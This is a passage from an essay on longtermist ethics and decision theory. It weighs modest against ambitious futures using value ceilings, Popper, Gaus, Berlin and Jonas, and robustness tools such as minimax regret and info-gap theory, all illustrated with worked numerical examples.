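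The case for stopping at a modest future is much stronger if there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad. Making a terrible world twice as large seems to make it twice as bad, however terrible it already was. Suppose that the best future is worth 1, common-sense utopia 0.8, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. People who already had common-sense utopia should not try for the best future if the attempt carried more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of the worst. But this view can also imply that extinction is preferable, as Pettigrew's model did. Extinction would be better than common-sense utopia if the utopia had more than about a 1 in 12,500 chance of turning into the worst future.

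### The trouble with ceilings

A ceiling on value causes difficulties whatever it applies to. Suppose it applies to the whole universe. Let W be the universe's total welfare, measured in common-sense utopias, and let the universe's value be W/(W + 1), which never reaches 1. If no one else exists, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and a civilisation with 100 times as much welfare is worth 0.99, so the modest future has about half the value of the ambitious one. If the universe already contains a million other common-sense utopias, the ambitious future adds about 100 times as much value as the modest one, as it would on a linear view.

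The universe is probably much bigger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it may well contain many other civilisations. A limit on the value of the whole universe would then be a weak defence of modest futures. It would also be strange if discovering happy aliens whom nobody could ever meet made common-sense utopia a poor use of humanity's opportunities.

If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, a plan that is clearly worse for the universe can score higher. Suppose that the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and that anything humanity adds beyond 5 doesn't count. Plan A adds 5 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 5 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 16 or 5. Plan B is better because both plans have the same chance of ending at 5, and its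 other outcome is 16 rather than 15. Yet Plan A scores 5 on average and Plan B scores 0, because the 16 that Plan B adds counts as only 5 and is canceled by the 5 it might subtract.

People who accept a ceiling on humanity's contribution must also decide how to combine good and bad. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 1) and x units of bad are worth −x/(x + 1). Humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad.

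| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, no bad |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract bad from good, then apply the ceiling | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Apply the limits to good and bad separately, then add | 0.41 | 0.83 |

With separate limits, the smaller and cleaner future is twice as good. This method can also be very strict. If a civilisation around all 10²² reachable stars used one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, its future wouldn't be mostly great. The good would be worth almost 1, but one star system's worth of bad would be worth −0.5, so the total would be just under 0.5. The same share of the world's current wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent.

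Subtracting bad from good first avoids this strictness but has its own odd result. Suppose a million galaxies of misery cancel the value of some larger number of happy galaxies, leaving a future no better than extinction. If people then add one common-sense utopia around a single star, the whole future becomes as good as that utopia alone, which makes it near-best on views where common-sense utopia is near-best.

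Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as the best future only on a narrow range of views, which they find implausible. Such a view must put a fairly low ceiling on value, apply that ceiling only to humanity's contribution, and subtract bad from good before applying it. But the idea that common-sense utopia is close to the best future isn't improbable just because few formulas support it, and linear views have unattractive consequences too. Someone could reasonably reject an abstract principle about combining value because they are more confident that common-sense utopia would be a superb outcome.

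### A planner who accepts several views

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans for someone unsure whether value has a ceiling. The safe plan has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table shows both plans' scores on three views, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values and counting eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

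| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling or floor | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If the planner finds the three views equally likely and averages the scores, the safe plan gets 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. A planner using this method would have responded by giving the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary decisions, which seems absurd.

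She could instead assume that the two views without a floor agree about how bad suffering is. The worst future is then worth −10,000 on both, so every score in the first row becomes 10,000 times as large. The safe plan now averages about 167 and the ambitious plan about 1,667. A statistical method that adjusts the scores so that they vary equally on every view puts the safe plan slightly ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively think that views without a ceiling should have more influence over choices among good outcomes, but they reach no firm conclusion about how to compare the views.

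### A small fraction of an enormous value

Measuring futures as shares of the best feasible one can also make good lives sound worthless. Moorhouse warned of this while answering readers' questions during an April 2026 discussion week, which Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. He said a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future may sound barren, but today's world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. The joy, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would be real, and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

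A bland future could therefore be a vast loss on a linear view even if everyone in it had a wonderful life. People who think a loss must be a loss to somebody will care much less about galaxies left unsettled. They would still have reason to object if caution denied people longer or better lives.

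## Arguments against aiming at an ideal end-state

Even if the best futures are far better than a safe and modest one, aiming at them may be a mistake. People might misjudge which future is best, or do terrible harm trying to reach it. Most twentieth-century philosophers who made this case were thinking of communism and fascism, but much of what they said applies to any plan that takes many generations.

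### Plans that nobody can correct

Karl Popper, whose "piecemeal engineering" MacAskill contrasts with viatopia, began writing against utopian politics in the late 1930s, while living in New Zealand. He called the two resulting works his "war effort" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). His eight-page *Utopia and Violence* (1948) later made the same case.

Popper argues that utopianism defeats itself. He uses the term for the view that a government can act rationally only if it first works out what the ideal society is and then judges every policy by whether it leads there. This view rests on the premise that an action is rational only if it serves some end. But science can't tell people which ends to choose, so supporters of rival ideals can't always settle their differences by argument. The ideal also takes a long time to build, and people's ideas change in the meantime.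 If they change their aim halfway, their earlier steps may have led away from the new one. Planners can prevent this only by keeping everyone loyal to the original blueprint, which means propaganda and the suppression of criticism.

If each generation can move society ten miles, a hundred generations walking in the same direction will cover 1,000 miles. If each picks a direction unrelated to the last, they will typically end up about 100 miles from where they started. A plan for humanity's next few thousand years would have to survive at least a hundred such changes of direction.

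Suppressing criticism also deprives the planners of information. And if they change ten institutions at once and life gets worse, any of 1,023 combinations of those changes could be to blame. *We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) describes two mistakes in Soviet planning. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, undertakers still had to make the other 200. Officials judged success by the amount of raw material used, so factories made chandeliers heavy enough to tear loose from the ceiling. Better computers might have prevented both mistakes, but the planners couldn't have used them to work out what kind of society to aim for.

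Popper recommends instead that we work for "the elimination of concrete evils rather than for the realization of abstract goods". On this approach, a government picks the most urgent evil, changes one institution, watches what happens and adjusts. He thinks people agree about evils more easily than about ideals because they suffer from the evils themselves or meet others who do.

In Forethought's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse says that some people think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, while others think it must be radically different, perhaps with other beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from advanced AI, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

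Popper accepted that ambitions could be large. For example, he saw no reason why an international court and police force shouldn't suppress wars of aggression. But his argument counts against some cautious strategies as well as utopian ones. A world government set up to prevent every catastrophe might have to reorganise most of society at once, and people might be unable to undo the changes.

MacAskill objects that piecemeal reform can't rank huge problems that arrive together. This isn't quite fair to Popper, who thought governments should reduce misery rather than increase happiness, starting with the most urgent misery (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But this rule doesn't handle risks well. Suppose that faster AI research would cure a disease ten years sooner and save 100 million lives, but would also add two percentage points to the chance that all eight billion people die. The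 expected loss is 160 million lives, more than the cure would save, so the research should slow down. But only the disease already has victims who can describe their suffering, so a government that deals with the evils people can already see would probably speed the research up. Forethought's essay on viatopia similarly warns that piecemeal reformers may take short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

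If Popper's rule of reducing misery were the whole of ethics, it would favor a painless end to humanity, because that would remove all misery. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958. Popper avoids this conclusion because he meant the rule as a guide for governments, to be combined with tolerance and resistance to tyranny.

Alexander instead objects that Popper considers only two options, fixing one problem at a time or rebuilding everything. Reformers could also design a single package of changes for a group of problems that affect one another.

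### When every single reform makes things worse

*The General Theory of Second Best*, a 1956 economics paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, explains why packages can matter. It shows that if one condition for an ideal economy can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

Suppose a steel company has no competitors and pays nothing for its pollution. Buyers would pay 100 for the first tonne of steel and 1 less for each further tonne. A tonne costs 20 to make, and its pollution does 50 worth of harm. The table shows the net benefit to society, after both costs, with and without two reforms that would break up the monopoly and tax pollution at 50 a tonne, respectively.

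| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution untaxed | 400 | −800 |
| Pollution taxed | 337.5 | 450 |

The monopolist makes only 40 tonnes of steel, to keep the price high, and this happens to limit pollution. Competition alone doubles output, and the extra pollution does more harm than the extra steel is worth. The tax alone cuts the monopolist's output to 15 tonnes, which is too little. With both reforms, companies make the ideal amount, 30 tonnes.

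Both sides of the dispute about ideals can use this example. A reformer who tries one change at a time, and keeps only changes that help, will stay at 400 forever. A utopian who knows that the ideal economy is competitive may break up the monopoly, fail to pass the tax and end up at −800. If she can't reverse the first reform, she should begin with the monopoly only if she is more than 96% sure of getting the tax as well. If she begins with the tax, she needs to be only about 56% sure of then breaking up the monopoly, because failure would do much less harm. So aiming for a distant ideal can make sense when the halfway point is tolerable, even if the chance of reaching the ideal is modest.

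### Judging societies from a distance

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed a general theory of this kind of problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures all possible societies as points in a landscape, where similar societies are close together and more just ones are higher. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the same picture for genes in 1932, and Alexander uses it against Popper.

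Gaus pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where better societies are higher and the ideal is the highest peak. He argues that knowing where that peak is helps only if the landscape has several peaks and some pattern to its heights. If the landscape is one smooth hill, people can reach the top by always walking uphill. If heights are random, getting close to the peak is useless, because a society that closely resembles the ideal could still be terrible.

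In those landscapes, however, people can judge with confidence only societies fairly similar to their own. They will sometimes have to choose between a sure improvement nearby and a move in another direction, towards an ideal they may have misjudged. Gaus calls this the Choice. People who always pursued the ideal could keep passing up real gains in justice for a society that might not be ideal after all.

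Choosing among possible futures makes the problem worse, because the one that somebody picks as ideal is likely to be one they overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose that people compare 100 distant societies, each really worth 60, and their estimates are typically wrong by 10 points in either direction. The most attractive of the 100 will then seem worth about 85.

But this is a reason to discount distant ideals rather than ignore them. If the true values of the 100 societies also differ by about 10 points, the society that looks best will, on average, seem to be worth about 95 but really be worth about 78, which is still well above the average of 60.

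A society that accepts only small improvements will stop at the first state that no small change can improve, however poor that state is. Ten yes-or-no reforms allow 1,024 possible societies. If their scores were entirely random, each would have a one-in-eleven chance of being better than all ten of the societies that differ from it by a single reform. About 93 would therefore be local peaks, and a cautious reformer could stop at any of them. Real scores would be less random, which would mean fewer peaks, but nobody knows how many fewer.

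Gaus's answer is an open society in which people with different ideals explore different parts of the landscape and learn from one another. Like Nozick's framework of many communities, this works best for ways of life that a small group can try. It helps less with choices that people can make only once, or only for the whole world.

### Whether a near miss is worth anything

A reader of Forethought's essays put a version of Gaus's problem to Moorhouse in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a great future to sailing to an island. The reader preferred to see society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to prioritise improving the ship. The reader still agreed that the best futures are a narrow target, and favoured ambitious changes such as reshaping institutions and even human moral psychology. But Forethought's own work suggests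 that people will probably not converge on the best future and that threats could ruin their attempts to trade. Even a society that aims for the island will therefore probably miss it, and the reader joked that missing would mean disaster rather than second best.

Whether to aim for the best future depends on how good the future would be if the attempt failed. Suppose the best future is worth 1, steady improvement would certainly lead to a future worth 0.10, and aiming for the best would succeed 5% of the time. If failure leads to a future worth 0.08, aiming for the best has an expected value of 0.126 and is the better choice. If failure leads to a future worth 0.02, the expected value falls to 0.069, and steady improvement is better. The two strategies are equal when failure leads to a future worth about 0.053.

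Narrowly missing an ideal future is worth most when the steps towards it are good in themselves. For example, a society that only partly succeeded in becoming wiser and freer would keep most of what it had gained. But if a society filled the galaxies with one kind of mind and was wrong about that mind's wellbeing, it might have wasted nearly everything.

Moorhouse accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the image of an island is misleading, because people can ask how well life is going on the ship before it arrives or after it misses. The value of the voyage might also depend on the route. He then separated two worries. One is that the plan with the best chance of a great future may not have the highest expected value. For example, people might give one ruler all the power and hope for good decisions. Suppose this gives a 12% chance of the best future, worth 1, and otherwise leads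 to one worth 0.02, while keeping power dispersed gives an 8% chance of the best future and otherwise leads to one worth 0.15. The expected value is then about 0.14 for concentrating power and 0.22 for dispersing it. Moorhouse found this worry fairly plausible. He replied that making great futures likelier is, like maxipok, only a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and that he doesn't think anyone would follow it absolutely.

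The other worry is that the plan with the highest expected value might be a long shot that usually ends badly. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this too, and said that plan may not be the right one to choose. He hoped that in practice, aiming for great futures and making ordinary ones a bit better would lead people to do much the same things. Both give people reason to resist concentrations of power, for instance. The reader responded by recommending Gaus's book, because the Choice is a case in which the two aims conflict.

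Like common-sense utopia, a future that falls far short of the ideal could be a huge improvement on the present. If today's world had a billionth of the value of the best feasible future, a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best future's value would be 10,000 times as good as today's world.

### Values that cannot all be realised

Popper and Gaus both allow that an ideal society may be possible, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought the idea was incoherent. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988, he recalled that nearly everything he read as a student assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to discover it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt that the answers are all compatible. Machiavelli wanted a state as strong as ancient Rome and saw that people who practised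 Christian humility could never build one. He didn't condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought nobody could combine them with the Roman ones.

Berlin saw many similar conflicts between values. Complete liberty for the powerful leaves the weak without a decent life, strict justice rules out mercy, and spontaneity is incompatible with careful planning. He concluded that some great goods can't exist together even in principle, so any choice may involve an irreparable loss.

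Berlin also thought that belief in a perfect society was dangerous, because any harm can seem justified if it brings permanent happiness. Twentieth-century leaders had sacrificed millions of people for such a future, and it never came. The numbers in this debate can be used to reason the same way. If Earth could support 10^16 more human lives, a one-in-a-million chance of securing them is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. But this arithmetic would excuse atrocities meant to prevent extinction as easily as those meant to build a utopia. Berlin's warning is therefore about ranking plans by expected value without moral limits, whether the goal is safety or perfection.

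He instead recommended a "precarious equilibrium", in which people trade values against one another case by case and avoid extremes of suffering. He granted that this "may seem a very flat answer", and later imagined his audience finding it "a little dull". ArtsJournal's *almanac 40* (2003) also quotes him admitting in conversation that an uneasy balance doesn't inspire the young, because they want absolutes.

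In both passages of the address, Berlin admits that his answer may be dull, not that life in the society it describes would be. He thought the utopian society would be the bland one. If everybody accepted the same goals, people would have only technical problems left to solve, with no role for moral and artistic imagination. A society in precarious balance, by contrast, constantly needs repair. Berlin valued utopias as works of imagination, because he thought nothing else widens people's sense of what is possible as much, but he objected to using them as guides to conduct.

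Conflict between values doesn't show that a modest society has reached its limit. Suppose a society can have any amounts of liberty and equality whose squares add up to at most 100. At the limit, people can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. But a society with 4 of each is well below the limit and could raise both to 7. Berlin calls his equilibrium the "first requirement" for a decent society, and a society that meets it can still try to do much better. A large civilisation could also have Roman virtues on one planet and Christian ones on another, although no single person or culture would combine them.

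Berlin's doubt that anyone can rank whole ways of life is harder to answer. Following the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, he thought it absurd to call Racine a better poet than Sophocles, since each belonged to a world with its own values. If the best futures can't be ranked either, none is the single best, and "40% of the best feasible value" has no clear meaning. The gambles that Moorhouse and MacAskill use to measure value work only if people can compare every future with every other. Some comparisons would still be easy. Berlin had no doubt, for example, that a society without slavery or torture is better than one with them.

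### When everything is at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a stricter argument for caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Its original German title echoes that of *The Principle of Hope*, by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch thought that human beings are unfinished. He found hints of a better world in daydreams, fairy tales, art and religion, and believed that hope could help create that world if people also studied what was really possible.

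Jonas thought modern technology had made this kind of hope too dangerous. When the whole of humanity is at stake, he argued, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. Evolution's small steps leave room for many mistakes, but technology's large steps don't. Technologies also gain momentum, so people who freely take the first step may be unable to avoid the next. Jonas also held that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's existence to improve their lives. He would let a leader risk everything to prevent the worst outcome, but never to achieve the best, because people can live without perfection.

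Jonas's position goes well beyond ordinary risk aversion. A project with a 99.9% chance of raising the value of humanity's future from 50 to 100 and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction (value 0) has an expected value of 99.9. Buchak's risk-averse planner, with r(p) = p², would value it at 99.8 and accept it, but Jonas would refuse it.

Jonas also rejected Bloch's view that humanity is unfinished. He thought past generations were already fully human, so humanity didn't need to risk its existence trying to complete itself. Like Berlin, he suspected that utopia would be hollow. In the world Bloch imagined, machines would do the necessary work and hobbies would become people's real occupations. Jonas thought that activities nobody needed would lose their seriousness.

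Jonas's rule is hard to apply when the forecast for doing nothing is also bad. If the same project would remove a 1% risk that a plague kills everyone, he could allow it as a rescue. But supporters of almost any ambitious project could present it as a rescue from something. A consistent version of the rule would compare the total risk with the project (0.1% in this case) and without it (1%), and choose the lower. That is close to maxipok and has the same weakness.

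Bloch could also have fairly replied that people can learn from fear what they could lose, but not what they have never had. A European in 1750 who was guided only by his fears might have defended a peaceful and stable order that included slavery.

### The ideal behind the study of catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp make almost the opposite complaint to the one about blandness. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that the study of existential risk already has a very ambitious ideal, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They identify three parts: transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to transform themselves; total utilitarianism; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future matter most. Their objection to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is part of this larger argument.

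Critics fear that a small and unrepresentative group is judging risks on behalf of everyone else. Researchers who want a highly technological future may treat dangerous technologies as inevitable and neglect the option of not building them. Suppose a technology carries a 1% risk of extinction but is the only route to a civilisation a thousand times larger. A total utilitarian who expects life there to be equally good should accept the risk. Someone who thinks the larger civilisation would be no better than the smaller one would see only added danger. Both might work to prevent extinction and still give governments opposite advice about the technology.

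Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of extinction from the study of which societies are good, and to give the public more say in both. This is possible for extinction, since people with very different ideals can study how an engineered virus might kill everyone, but much harder for permanent losses that leave people alive. Researchers can't say whether an everlasting world government would be a catastrophe without some view of what it would destroy. Even MacAskill's viatopia includes technological capability and abundance, which Cremer and Kemp might see as part of the same vision.

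Refusing to name any ends also carries a risk. In its essay, Forethought warns that without a positive vision, humanity may get whatever markets and competition between states produce, with little reason to think the result will be nearly as good as it could be. If people pursue happiness privately, as Popper wanted, the world could lose its valleys without anyone holding that as an ideal. For example, if a developer would pay $10 million for a valley and 5,000 residents could each pay $1,000 to preserve it, the developer can outbid them by two to one.

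Governments can limit markets without agreeing on an ideal society, and Popper himself wanted them to guarantee a minimum income. But aiming only to remove evils gives a government little guidance on how people should divide outer space or what kinds of minds they should create. Cremer and Kemp object to one group's ideal having so much influence. Their objection is a reason to describe many rival ideals in detail and let the public debate them. Researchers could do this without adopting any of the ideals as a plan.

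## Tests that can be run on a strategy

Once researchers have described rival futures in detail, they can also check whether a strategy for reaching one of them is too cautious. They can ask whether slightly less caution would be better, compare the strategy with bolder ones across many scenarios, or measure how far its results could differ from the best estimate before the strategy fails. They can also work out what it would have recommended in the past.

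### A little more caution, or a little less

Suppose a law requires 30 years of review before anyone takes an irreversible step. Most people might think 20 years would be reckless and 40 would be a waste of time. Perhaps 30 is the best number, but people may prefer it only because it is already the law.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. The test is for someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction, such as lengthening the review, would make things worse. She then considers changing it in the other direction. If she thinks that would be worse too, she has to explain why the present level is better than all those near it. Few levels are better than all their neighbors, so society is unlikely to have landed on one by chance. If she has no explanation, she should suspect that she is biased towards the status quo.

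Psychologists and economists have found this bias in many settings. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a cheaper, less reliable one. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply and 58% of those with the less reliable one preferred what they had. Under 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

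The civilisation in the opening example refused to lengthen people's lives. A US presidential council on bioethics took a similar position in its report *Beyond Therapy*. The council listed several problems with much longer lives, but said it would not want shorter lives either and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both changes would be bad, it should give an argument for the present length.

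People can often meet this challenge. In the example of the 30-year review, suppose humanity has a 92% chance of survival and surviving futures are worth 61 on average. A 20-year review would lower the chance of survival to 90% but raise the average value to 62, because good projects would start sooner. A 40-year review would raise the chance of survival to 93% but lower the average value to 60. The expected values are 55.8 for 20 years, 56.1 for 30 and 55.8 for 40, so the present law, with its 30-year review, is best. But if a 40-year review raised survival to 94%, it would be better. A defender of the law therefore has to know the effect on survival to within about half a percentage point, and nobody knows it that precisely.

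She could also argue that trial and error has already found the best level of caution. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument about the size of the human heart, because natural selection would have removed hearts that were much too large or too small for the body. The argument is weak for caution against extinction, because no society has tried several levels and kept the one that worked.

Another possible reply is that change itself takes effort and money. Bostrom and Ord think this may justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement, although the metric system is better. But the effort and money are spent only once, while the benefits continue, so this reply is weak for a civilisation that expects to last millions of years. Uncertainty about the results favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, because a change could turn out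 better than expected as well as worse.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test deals with several of these replies at once. In their example, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use a permanent gene therapy to restore their intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anybody would add new poison to prevent this, which is a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

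For the review law, the natural change might be a shortage of inspectors that stretches reviews from 30 years to 40. The government simplifies its rules to bring them back to 30. When the shortage ends, reviews will fall to 20 years unless the government restores the old rules. Anyone who would keep the simpler rules then has a good reason to adopt them today. But a sensible person might want the old rules back because she values the extra decade of thought, so the answer is much less obvious than in the poison case.

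The test also can't detect consistent overcaution. Someone who always wants a longer review passes it, because she doesn't think the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord point out that the test is also weaker for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best. A planner can use it to question a choice between 30 and 35 years of review, but it is little help in choosing between 30 years and 30,000.

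### Regret across scenarios

A planner choosing between whole strategies needs to compare how they would do in different circumstances. Suppose she has three strategies and considers three scenarios. Under the cautious strategy, she avoids all irreversible steps. Under the steered strategy, she takes them one at a time after careful trials, and under the bold strategy, she takes them as soon as she can. In the bad scenario, most new technologies turn out to be dangerous. In the excellent one, most are safe and make life far better. The middling scenario lies between them.

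A strategy's regret in a scenario is the best score any of the strategies gets there, minus its own score. The statistician L. J. Savage suggested choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. The table gives each strategy's score, with its regret in brackets.

| Strategy | Bad | Middling | Excellent | Largest regret, first two scenarios | Largest regret, all three |
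|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 (0) | 45 (10) | 50 (50) | 10 | 50 |
| Steered | 25 (15) | 55 (0) | 90 (10) | 15 | 15 |
| Bold | 0 (40) | 50 (5) | 100 (0) | 40 | 40 |

If the planner considers only the bad and middling scenarios, she chooses the cautious strategy. If she adds the excellent scenario, she chooses the steered strategy. None of the scores has changed, but she can now see how much she would lose by being cautious if things went well. A planner who followed maximin, which compares only each strategy's worst score, would choose the cautious strategy both times.

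Researchers who write scenarios only about disasters and near-disasters may recommend caution because they left out excellent outcomes. In this example, the excellent scenario could be much less good and still change the result. The planner switches to the steered strategy once the cautious one falls more than 15 points behind the best, provided that the steered one stays within 15 points of the best.

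In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes turned this kind of comparison into a full method at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They meant it for decisions in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how good those outcomes would be. Analysts start by listing the actions people could take now, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways these might interact and the standards for judging the results. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios.

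The analysts look for a strategy with fairly small regret across a wide range of these scenarios. The computer then searches for scenarios in which that strategy does badly, and the analysts look for one that would do better there. They repeat this until they have a strategy they can accept and know where it would fail.

Lempert and colleagues warn that the method is most likely to mislead when the scenarios are too much alike. They would rather include a few impossible futures than omit an important one, since people can later examine the doubtful ones and remove them. Ideally, the set would contain every plausible future in which one of the strategies fails by somebody's standards. For a cautious strategy, these include futures in which an ambitious plan would have gone extremely well.

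The best choice depends on the planner's standards as much as on the scenarios. Suppose the planner thinks value has a ceiling of 60, so anything higher counts as 60. In the excellent scenario, the cautious strategy then scores 50 and the others score 60. The cautious strategy's largest regret across all three scenarios falls to 10, and it becomes the best choice again.

Minimax regret has its own faults because it ignores probabilities. An enthusiast for the bold strategy could add a scenario in which it scores 1,000 and the others score no more than before. The planner would then have to choose the bold strategy, however unlikely the scenario. Lempert and colleagues mention this oversensitivity to unlikely extremes, and add that group members can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures.

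Adding a strategy that the planner rejects can still change which one she chooses. Suppose someone proposes moving everyone into bunkers, which would score 80 in the bad scenario and 0 in the other two. Its largest regret is 100, so the planner rejects it. But it does so well in the bad scenario that it raises the steered strategy's largest regret to 55, while the cautious strategy's stays at 50. The planner therefore switches from the steered strategy to the cautious one.

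Lempert and colleagues suggest bringing in probabilities late in the analysis and asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the bad and middling scenarios in the original table are equally likely. The cautious strategy then has the highest expected score if the excellent scenario has a probability below about 6%. The steered strategy is best between 6% and 60%, and the bold one above 60%. The planner only has to decide which of these ranges the probability falls in.

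Lempert and colleagues tried their method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They recommend strategies that respond to new information, written as explicit procedures with first steps, trends to watch and responses to changes in those trends. They also warn that decision-makers may pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else. A planner can use the method to check for this. If the strategy is that people will settle other stars "when they are ready", but it includes no observation that would count as being ready, the computer has no condition to test, and the planner should score it as a strategy of never going.

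### How much can go wrong, and how much can go right

Lempert and colleagues expected most users of their method to worry a good deal about losses. They accepted that some people, such as entrepreneurs or leaders who think their nation has been wronged, care more about a rare chance of a huge gain. For such people, the group pointed to the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, which measures protection against failure and openness to good luck separately.

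Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, starts from a best estimate of whatever is uncertain and asks how far the truth could be from it. This distance is called the horizon of uncertainty, h. When h is 0, the estimate is exactly right, and as h grows, the range of possibilities widens without limit. The theory uses no probabilities, so a planner doesn't have to say how likely any distance is.

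She does have to choose an essential value, below which the result counts as a failure, and a much higher windfall value. The two measures for a strategy are then:

robustness = the largest h at which even the worst possible result reaches the essential value

opportuneness = the smallest h at which the best possible result reaches the windfall value

High robustness is good because it means the estimate can be badly wrong before the strategy fails. Low opportuneness is also good, despite the name, because it means a small surprise is enough to make a windfall possible.

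Suppose the planner's best estimate is 50 for the cautious strategy and 60 for both the steered and the bold ones. For each unit of h, the result can move by up to 10 points in either direction under the cautious strategy, 12 under the steered one and 30 under the bold one. She sets the windfall value at 90 and tries two essential values.

| Strategy | Robustness, essential value 30 | Robustness, essential value 48 | Opportuneness, windfall value 90 |
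|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Steered | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Bold | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

With an essential value of 30, the cautious strategy is twice as robust as the bold one, but it needs a surprise four times as large to produce a windfall. The steered strategy is better than the cautious one on both measures. Safety and openness to windfalls therefore don't always conflict, and a planner who gave up one without looking for a strategy like this would be doing so needlessly.

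The ranking of two strategies can also depend on the essential value, the threshold below which a future counts as a failure. If the planner sets it at 30, the cautious strategy looks much safer than the bold one. If she sets it at 48, the bold strategy is more robust, because the cautious one was never expected to do much better than 48. The ranking reverses at 45. Anyone who calls a strategy safe should therefore specify which outcomes they count as failures.

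In Ben-Haim's *Evidence and uncertainty* (2024), the two measures always conflict, but only because opportuneness is defined differently there, as the smallest h at which the result could be surprisingly bad. Ben-Haim counts such a result as an opportunity because people can learn from it. An engineer, for example, might put a very heavy load on a structure to find the flaws in its design. A choice that makes bad results harder to reach also makes such lessons harder to get. Ben-Haim notes that the usual two measures can improve together, but the conflict here still describes a real drawback of caution, since a civilisation that never comes near failure may not find out where its limits are.

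Info-gap theory measures both robustness and opportuneness, but in practice it gives robustness more weight. Ben-Haim expects most decision-makers to rank their options by robustness and to use opportuneness only for fine-tuning. A planner who does this considers large gains only to break near-ties. She can give them more weight by deciding beforehand how much robustness is enough, then choosing the strategy with the best opportuneness among those that have at least that much. In the example, with an essential value of 30, she would choose the bold strategy if a robustness of 1 is enough and the steered one if she needs 2.

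Critics also doubt that the robustness measure is new or suited to severe uncertainty. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that the measure is a simple case of maximin. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) shows that, under fairly general conditions, an info-gap solution also solves a related minimax problem. If so, ranking strategies by robustness neglects good outcomes much as maximin does.

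The mathematician Sniedovich objects that the analysis stays close to the best estimate, which may be far from the truth under severe uncertainty. Suppose one plan is worth at least 30 until h reaches 2, but could be worth nothing beyond that. Another is worth at least 30 until h reaches 1.9, and at least 29 beyond that. If the essential value is 30, the planner prefers the first plan because it is slightly more robust, but the second is far safer if her estimate is badly wrong. Estimates about civilisations thousands of years from now are likely to be that wrong, so she should also check how each plan performs well beyond the h at which it could first fall below 30.

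The RAND method does this better, because its scenarios don't have to be close to any estimate. But the two approaches may not differ much in practice. Ben-Haim cites a 2012 comparison in which Hall and colleagues applied both to greenhouse-gas policy and got broadly similar recommendations.

### Trying a strategy on the past

All of these procedures use made-up scores. Researchers can get some real evidence by applying a strategy to past decisions, using only what people knew at the time, and comparing the resulting recommendations with what happened. Investors call this back-testing.

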